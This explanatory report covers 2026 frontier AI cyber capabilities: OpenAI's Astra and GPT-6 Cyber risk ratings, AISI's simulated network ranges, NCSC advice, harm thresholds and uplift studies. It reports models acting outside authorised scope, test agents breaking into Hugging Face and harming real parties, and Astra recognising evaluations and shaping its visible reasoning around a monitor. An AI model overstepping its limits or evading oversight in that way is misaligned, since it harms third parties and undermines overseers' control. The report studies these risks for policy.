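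Astra never attacked the decoy. This is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already knew about, and Astra might behave differently in an untested situation. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Astra may also have recognised it was being tested. In a simulation of ordinary programming work, 8.83% of tasks produced written reasoning that showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.56% for Sol. AISI later found that Astra, too, sometimes acted outside its authorised scope in simulated tests.

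Containment also failed, since the agents should not have been able to reach another company whatever they tried. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the tests. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Even if that is true, evaluators have to switch off refusals to measure a model's full ability, so the most dangerous tests run without the safeguards that justify a public release and depend on isolation alone. OpenAI has since strengthened its network controls and now runs a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout.

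The incident was therefore mainly a failure of behaviour and containment, and the High rating may have been correct. But the rating had not led OpenAI to protect its own testing well enough. A High model that ignored its limits was already dangerous enough to need strict internal controls, which the company introduced only after the break-in and tightened further when it suspected that Astra was Critical.

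For Astra, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to outside users. A system checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the work. The system runs alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before it reacts. It also relies partly on the model's reasoning, which has become less informative because, OpenAI found, Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does.

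### GPT-6 Cyber and a different case for release

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model that it also rated Critical. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, only 6 points above Astra. There is much more evidence from real software. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 with the same testing system.

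Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Hundreds of exploits for one kernel don't by themselves show that the model can exploit many systems. Its other results are better evidence for that part of the threshold. It completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, whose targets include several products that companies use. In a mock power plant, it found two unknown flaws in engineering software for protective equipment. The scale of the kernel work also makes the model's reliability easier to judge. The model exploited 55% of the kernel flaws it had reproduced, and The Vanguard USA relays a cost of $1.2 million for the whole project, or roughly $1,270 for each exploited flaw.

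OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Daybreak Red customers and monitored their use. For high-risk tools, it also restricted the internet addresses customers can connect from. OpenAI couldn't use Astra's refusals to justify this release, because GPT-6 Cyber is meant to do the work that Astra refuses. Astra refused every RemoteExploitBench task, even with Daybreak Blue. The limited release resembles Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, except that OpenAI's restriction follows from a rating under its own policy.

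To keep GPT-6 Cyber within its users' instructions, OpenAI also trained it in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. In honeypot tests, the model always stayed within scope when given a prompt about the limits of the work. Without the prompt, it did so 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At 99.93%, there is about an even chance of at least one violation in 1,000 such runs, though ordinary work should present fewer opportunities to go out of scope than a honeypot test does.

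The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that the limits of Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Researchers can avoid those limits by using GPT-6 Cyber, but so far it is available only to customers OpenAI selects.

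## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

OpenAI based its Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra largely on tests it had designed and run itself. AISI also tests models and publishes its findings, but it leaves release decisions to the developers. In April 2026 it found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Mythos Preview. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that the public could already use GPT-5.5, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from general release.

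AISI's cyber ranges are useful for judging progress because models from competing companies have attempted the same simulated networks. Between April and December 2026, AISI reported the first completions of three of these networks.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", as described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's first study of its ranges, published in February or March 2026, covered seven models and two ranges. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

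On 13 April, AISI (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it. The news site Digital Today gives its result as 2 of 10, while AISI's May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 3 of 10 and doesn't explain the difference. The post also reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

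An attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of an attempt that long at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 an attempt, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts costs about $280 per completed attack.

With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 21. A small improvement could also produce such a rise. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, the model's success rate per step would only need to increase from about 96% to about 98%. Later results removed most of the doubt about the trend. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation in AISI's July comparison, so the range was close to saturation about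 three months after a model first finished it.

AISI concluded that these models could attack small, undefended company networks by themselves once they had access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended organisations, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as having seven steps. That is far fewer than The Last Ones, but Cooling Tower proved harder, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty. AISI used the same limit of 100 million tokens, so a full attempt would also cost about $85 at the Opus price.

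When AISI reported on GPT-5.5 on 30 April, no model had completed Cooling Tower. About two weeks later, AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI said that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

The jump in success rate on Cooling Tower may have been smaller than it looks. If an earlier model had failed ten attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), while three successes in ten are compatible with a rate from about 7% to 65%. These ranges overlap, so some of the improvement could be luck. The newer checkpoint also did better on The Last Ones, which makes a real improvement more likely. But if luck did play a part, the earlier models were closer to completing Cooling Tower than one would expect from their lack of successes.

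As with The Last Ones, AISI did not claim that the result would apply to defended systems. A real plant might have staff watching the equipment, as well as safety devices that work independently of the network. Three successes are also too few to establish that a model could attack an industrial system reliably.

### Measuring progress by the length of the task

Two ranges are too few to estimate how fast models are improving, so AISI uses its "narrow cyber suite", a larger set of self-contained tasks such as exploiting a website or working out how a program functions. It adapted a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The method has three steps:

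- AISI assigns each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
- It runs a model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each.
- It uses the success rates to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This length is the model's time horizon.

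AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of this kind that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may need much more or less time. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one task in under 11 minutes that might take an expert 12 hours.

Giving older and newer models the same token limit makes their results easier to compare. The limit also keeps the horizon measurable. Without it, recent models succeed so often that no tasks in the suite are long enough to bring their success rate down to 80%.

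Keeping the results comparable means the time horizon understates what the models can do, because the limit is one-fortieth of the budget on the ranges and AISI gives the models only a simple set of tools.

The token limit probably also makes progress look slower. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low limit reduces their scores more. AISI later reported that raising its compute limits changed how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

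In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled about every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents this as an upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. These estimates correspond to growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold per year, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the trends report relied on experts' estimates of task length and covered models from as early as 2023.

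The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on one exceptional model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar estimate, 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. If the trend passed through Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at the end of September 2025, doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the horizon to about 42 minutes by mid-April 2026. Within the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend, but that would hardly explain a gap of more than tenfold.

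Six tasks are not enough to measure the new horizon accurately, and AISI has few human timings for them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from this suite where these models would start to fail. It therefore left open whether the two models were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, it has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines.

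AISI's earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses planted for the model to find, so a solution was certain to exist. Zero Energy contained no planted weaknesses. A model began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover a stored credential for the research network's main administrator account. AISI told it this goal but gave it no hints.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
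|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost per success | $168 | $429 | |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed on the earlier ranges. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

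These results are much clearer than the change from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones. At 95% confidence, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate above 78% under the test conditions. For GPT-6 Astra the lower bound is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. If Sol also had 12 runs, its true rate was below 22%, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It concluded that both Astra models could compromise a simulated, hardened company network with no known way in. This finding supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

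AISI listed many limits to this conclusion. Some make a real attack look easier than it would be, and others make it look harder. The effects in this table are inferences from the conditions that AISI and Help Net Security describe.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Overstates what users of the public versions could do |
| No person or AI system responded to alerts | Overstates success against a monitored network |
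| Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off, because they worked poorly on the simulated machines | Overstates success where those protections are on |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Overstates success against fully updated systems |
| A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services directly | Overstates success from outside the network |
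| The goal was a single credential | Overstates success at attacks that also require stealing data or disrupting work |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear, because most organisations use cloud services |
| The network had no real users and no accumulated old systems | Probably understates success, because these are common sources of weakness |
| The models had no internet access | Probably understates success, because an attacker can look things up |
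| No person helped the models, and AISI could have used better tools and larger budgets | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with them |

The misconfiguration is the most awkward of these limits. AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before reaching the internal ones, but the network was poorly isolated and they could skip that stage. The result is still useful because security testers often assume that an attacker is already inside. If Sol attacked the same faulty network, the error doesn't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed.

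The missing credential protections may also matter, because intruders often move through a network by collecting login details from machines they already control. AISI reported no test with the protections on, so it is unclear how much they would have slowed the models.

Cutting the range off from the internet kept the models from attacking anyone outside it. AISI had reason to be careful because it had disclosed earlier in 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between networks and to start some runs outside the company and others inside it. The different starting points should show whether the models can get in as well as what they can do afterwards.

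### What the National Cyber Security Centre advised

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help, as Help Net Security reports. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

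This inference is reasonable but not certain. A model that can break into a well-protected network can probably break into a similar one with fewer protections. But many real networks are of a different kind from the simulated ones, especially those that depend on cloud services, and some have people watching who could interrupt the attack. The claim about "some share" of networks is therefore easier to defend than a claim about a typical network.

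Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also expected open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, based on AISI's estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones. His practical advice included the following:

- Disconnect services from the internet unless they need to be there, and keep a record of who is responsible for the rest.
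- Fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.
- Monitor continuously for intruders, and prepare to isolate and restore affected systems.
- Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords, protect administrator accounts, and keep tested backups.

None of these measures is new, as Haigh acknowledged. Most of them also help against weaker models and human attackers, so the case for them doesn't depend on whether Astra could defeat the best defenders. A defender can therefore act on the Zero Energy result without settling how far it applies to real networks, but a developer using it to decide on a release needs to know that more precisely.

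### How long the failures lasted

| Range | Earlier failure | First reported success | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | AISI's first range study, February or March 2026 | Mythos Preview, 13 April | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Cooling Tower | Still unsolved on 30 April | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, May | About 2 weeks |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card OpenAI published on 9 July | GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September | 8 weeks between the models |

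The Zero Energy row compares the dates of the models, because AISI reported Sol's failure and Astra's success together in December.

AISI did not expect this pace. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". CursDeGuvernare adds that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them. If the people who built the test misjudged how long models would take to solve it, a developer's guess about its next model deserves little confidence.

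GPT-5.5's failure on Cooling Tower is still evidence of what GPT-5.5 can do under AISI's test conditions, even after a later model succeeds. It is much weaker evidence of what the next version will do, or what the same model could do with better tools and a larger budget. In April, Anthropic could have cited Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower as evidence that the model could not complete an attack on an industrial system. By mid-May, that evidence would no longer have applied to the newest version of the same model.

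Two weeks is much less time than a developer needs to prepare. If new safeguards take six months to build and test, a developer that waits to start until a model passes the hardest test then has to hold that model back for six months or release it without the safeguards. At the pace of 2026, a developer would have to start while its models were still failing the test, though waiting for a success might have been sensible if tests stayed unsolved for years.

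A failure can also give false reassurance about the model that failed. Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet models from its GPT-5.6 family broke into Hugging Face in July.

The attacks that followed in the autumn also suggest that a model's failure on a hardened range doesn't rule out real AI-assisted attacks. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* states that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness, and a count of reports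 doesn't measure damage.

### A solved range and a defended company

A model that solves a range can't necessarily break into every company. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that spent two weeks in late October and early November 2026 trying to obtain credentials for the cloud services of Perplexity, an AI company. At its peak, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and it used more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses to avoid being blocked. Perplexity's monitoring detected the activity, and its access checks stopped every attempt.

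The same operation got much further at two other companies. At one, the agent found a working credential that had been deleted from the code but was still in its history, and used it to take control of a customer's workspace. At the other, it logged in through an exposed demonstration system and installed a program that kept running commands for 15 hours. Both companies had the kind of weakness that the NCSC's advice is meant to prevent.

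The agent's persistence helps to explain why such openings matter. Perplexity found that the agent had recorded 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later returned to 19 of them to try something new. A human intruder might have given up earlier. But persistence also made the agent easier to notice, and AISI's ranges had no one who would have responded to tens of thousands of suspicious requests.

The case is only an illustration, because the three companies differed in more than the quality of their defences. Perplexity also wrote the account of its own success and has an interest in showing that its controls worked. The agent may have been less capable than Astra, so its failure at Perplexity doesn't show that the same defences would stop the strongest models.

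## How much harm counts as significant

AISI's tests show that the newest models can take over a simulated company network, but not how often anyone would try this against a real company or how much harm it would do. To call a risk significant, a developer needs to estimate both and compare the estimates with a standard. Some policies and laws set one in deaths and dollars, but their dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 100, and none gives a probability.

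### Definitions of severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets the highest threshold. Under this policy, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose a high threshold to concentrate on the worst risks, and it handles smaller harms through other safety measures.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much lower bar for what it calls catastrophic risk. The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. The definition might therefore exclude a campaign like GTG-1002, in which people approved the main steps, however much damage it did.

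New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk of cyberattacks without giving a number, and developers who sign it define their own risk tiers. Some companies have also chosen their own numbers, and Stelling and colleagues quote one from xAI.

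| Source | People harmed | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI tracks only risks that are new since 2021 and whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy |
| xAI's policy | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
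| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | A single incident; cyberattacks count only without meaningful human oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025 version) | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | The model causes or materially enables the harm |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems |

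OpenAI has to work with several of these definitions at once. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian law and the EU code, uses the threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its summary mentions more than 50 fatalities, whereas the statute also counts serious injuries. But the framework's two upper tiers for cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

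OpenAI probably set those thresholds by deciding which abilities would change what attackers can do, and the harm figures had little influence. If it had derived the thresholds from an amount of harm, lowering that amount more than a hundredfold should have lowered them too. It could also be that any model with these abilities could cause either amount of harm, but OpenAI doesn't argue this.

The higher threshold, Critical, may also change. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to its announcement of the 2025 version.

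### Adding probability

These definitions specify how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. Suppose an attack would cost $200 billion. The expected loss is $200,000 if a release adds a one-in-a-million chance of that attack, and $20 billion if it adds a one-in-ten chance. Both releases involve severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed expresses the risk it will accept as severity multiplied by probability, or documents a process for deciding how much risk to accept.

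In a hypothetical case, criminals attempt a certain type of attack 200 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $200 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises by $100 million, to $300 million a year.

| Effect of the model | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
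|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2% | $50 million | $200 million |
| Attacks succeed more often | 200 | 3% | $50 million | $300 million |
| Attackers make more attempts | 300 | 2% | $50 million | $300 million |
| Both | 300 | 3% | $50 million | $450 million |
| Both, and attackers reach richer victims | 300 | 3% | $80 million | $720 million |

A model that only lets criminals make 50% more attempts does as much damage as one that makes each attempt 50% more likely to succeed. Tests of whether a model can solve hard tasks would be more likely to detect the second model. The effects multiply, so three increases of 50%, 50% and 60% together raise the loss by 260%. A developer who looked at each increase separately and judged it modest would badly underestimate their combined effect.

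### What the industry means by significant

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that most of its member firms' policies contain some version of two thresholds. The first is met when a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

The agreement doesn't cover what "significantly" means. According to the Forum, the policies call the necessary uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer has to decide what that means. The policies also assume different attackers. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks, while Microsoft's High level starts with low-skilled attackers. One of Meta's thresholds involves no human attacker and requires the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate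 network. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if everyone agreed on its test results.

A few companies set more specific thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published thresholds, including one from the developer Magic. Magic's threshold applies if a malicious expert can find new zero-days or break into critical infrastructure at a tenth of the previous cost. It also applies if someone with the skills of a talented computer science student has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure given three months and $1 million of computing. This second condition specifies the attacker, the time and the budget, but not the probability.

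The Forum points out that most of these policies focus on low-skilled attackers and rarely cover highly skilled, well-funded groups, who may gain less from a model but could do the most harm. In the example, help for novices mainly increases the number of attempts, while help for experts may increase the loss per success.

CSIS's definition fits the calculation better. A capability is dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. It is significantly dangerous when this expands who can cause the harm, or substantially increases its speed, scale, reliability or concealment. A developer could estimate most of these effects separately. But CSIS gives no number for "substantially" either, so a developer would know what to measure but not how much is too much.

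Benefits to defenders complicate the judgement further. The Forum says that firms must weigh them, because the ability to find a flaw helps people fix it as well as exploit it, but it gives no method for doing so. CSIS gives two examples of these benefits. AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

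Subtracting the benefits from the harm would hide who bears the loss. Suppose a release raises the success rate of attacks from 2% to 3%, but half of the 200 attempts target organisations that use the model for defence, where the rate falls to 1%. The total expected loss stays at $200 million, but those organisations now lose $50 million instead of $100 million, and the others lose $150 million. The Forum warns that advanced defensive tools may reach only well-resourced organisations, so the others would probably be mostly small companies, hospitals and local authorities.

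### Three baselines for marginal risk

CSIS recommends measuring marginal risk against the tools an attacker already has, and likens this to the approach in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines on AI model misuse. The principle is widely accepted, but developers disagree about which tools to compare with. In the invented example, suppose the new model brings the expected loss to $300 million a year.

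| Baseline | Loss without the new model | Increase caused by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200 million | $100 million |
| AI tools that attackers commonly use today | $270 million | $30 million |
| The best rival model that attackers can obtain | $295 million | $5 million |

The model and the harm are the same in every row, but a developer could call the risk large or negligible depending on which baseline it chooses.

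Policies differ, sometimes within one document, on which tools a model should be compared with. OpenAI counts a risk as new only if nobody could achieve the outcome with tools like those available in 2021 and no frontier AI. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons also refers to the tools of 2021. Its High threshold for cyberattacks gives no date and refers only to "existing bottlenecks", which could mean those of 2021 or today. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta commits to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this would not cover a model whose abilities attackers could already get elsewhere.

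The best argument for comparing a model with current tools is that this measures how much harm withholding it would prevent. If attackers can already cause $295 million in losses with a rival model, refusing to release this one prevents at most $5 million. The argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases add up, as in the earlier calculation with ten releases. Comparing with current tools is more relevant when deciding whether to withhold a particular model, and a fixed baseline when judging whether safeguards across the industry are adequate.

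OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised policy objected to this clause. Stelling and colleagues, who found a similar clause in Anthropic's policy, object that such clauses tie safety standards to competitors' actions rather than to an absolute level of risk.

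The conditions partly address this objection, because OpenAI can't just match a careless competitor. But its safeguards only have to be more protective than those of the least careful developer. If that developer has published an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove, as with GLM-5.3, almost any safeguard meets that standard. The limit on overall risk is then the only condition that constrains OpenAI much, and it depends on the undefined word "meaningfully".

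### What trials with people can detect

Trials that measure uplift in people are rare. The Frontier Model Forum lists more than 40 public documents that describe or refer to evaluations of offensive cyber capabilities, and labels only two of them as containing an uplift study. Both concern Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024.

CyberSecEval 3 describes a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half not. Each participant first attempted a simulated attack with internet access but no AI model, then a different attack of similar difficulty with the largest Llama 3 model as well. Meta compared how many phases of each attack they completed and found no significant uplift for either group.

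This was a reasonable first attempt, but the design can't separate the effect of the model from other differences between the rounds. Everyone used the model in the second round, when they had already practised and might have been tired. The second attack may also have been slightly harder or easier than the first. Randomly assigning people to work with or without the model avoids these problems.

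The study was also small. With 31 people in a group, each measured twice, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about half the standard deviation of individual changes. For example, if those changes have a standard deviation of two phases, the study would probably miss an average gain of half a phase.

The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues in 2025 and 2026 improved on this by assigning its 157 participants at random, but it was too small to reliably detect an effect as large as the 18-point gain it observed among novices. CSIS reports a similar result from a biology trial, in which access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether the 153 participants completed multi-stage laboratory work.

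A statistically insignificant result is especially weak evidence when few people succeed without the model. Suppose a trial has 76 people in each group and 5% of those without the model complete the task. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raises completion to about 20%. If the model doubles completion to 10%, the trial has about a 20% chance of detecting the increase, and it would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

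The increase from 2% to 3% in the expected-loss example would be even harder to detect. It costs $100 million a year, but a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to find it. Nobody is likely to recruit that many skilled participants, so effects that matter in practice can be too small for any realistic trial of complete attacks to detect.

Researchers can detect uplift more easily by measuring intermediate steps, because more people succeed at them. In another biology study that CSIS describes, people without expertise who used a frontier model as well as the internet had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used the internet alone. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with the model as well. A written protocol is still far from a finished virus, because the laboratory work remains.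 Cyberattacks may have no such physical barrier, and an AI agent can often carry out the later steps too. Uplift on one step is therefore more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology, though it doesn't show that the whole attack would succeed.

A small trial would be more useful if developers reported the range of effects consistent with its results. Suppose 4 of 76 people complete an attack without the model and 6 of 76 with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 11, so the model could still triple the success rate. To use a trial as evidence of safety, a developer should decide beforehand how much uplift it could tolerate, then show that the whole interval lies below that amount.

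### From a benchmark score to annual damage

Trials can't supply all the numbers, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for a different type of attack, such as ransomware or disruption of infrastructure. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The invented example above has the same structure, except that it combines the first two factors.

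For each type of attack, the researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the damage done with little or no use of AI. To estimate the probability of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which consists of tasks based on flaws that companies have paid people to report.

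In a simplified example, an attacker must get in, move through the network and reach valuable data, with success probabilities of 20%, 50% and 20%. The whole attack succeeds in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2% of attempts. An expert learns that a model can solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty, and judges that this ability would raise the attacker's chance of getting in to 30%. The attack would then succeed in 3% of attempts, and the expected loss would rise by half. The increase from 20% to 30% is entirely the expert's estimate, since the benchmark measures only the difficulty of the tasks the model can solve.

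For one of the risk models, Murray and colleagues collected such estimates from nine cybersecurity experts using a modified Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. To cover more risk models, they also used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the resulting estimates for implausible values. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities. On quantities such as the number of attackers, they often predicted much less uplift and were less uncertain. If the human experts are right, results that rely on the simulated ones understate the risk.

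The best AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further for AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. This is some evidence against policies that consider only novices, or only the ability to complete an attack.

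The results are highly uncertain. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which developers most need to judge.

Murray and colleagues combined the uncertainties using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. In the invented example, suppose an expert's central estimates are 200 attempts, a 3% success rate and $50 million per success, and the expert is 90% confident that each is right to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the annual loss runs from about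 $90 million to $1 billion. The loss would be about $38 million if all three estimates were too high by a factor of two, and $2.4 billion if all three were too low by the same factor.

Simulating each expert's estimates separately and then pooling the results also preserves disagreement. If one expert expects $100 million in losses and another expects $1 billion, averaging gives $550 million, which neither believes, while the pooled results show both possibilities.

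These ranges are too wide for the absolute figures to support a release decision, and Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers that way. Relative increases may be more reliable. If a model raises the success rate by 50% and changes nothing else, the expected loss rises by 50%, whether there are 100 attempts a year or 400. Publishing the numbers also lets other experts identify which estimate they disagree with, which they can't do when a developer says only that uplift is not significant.

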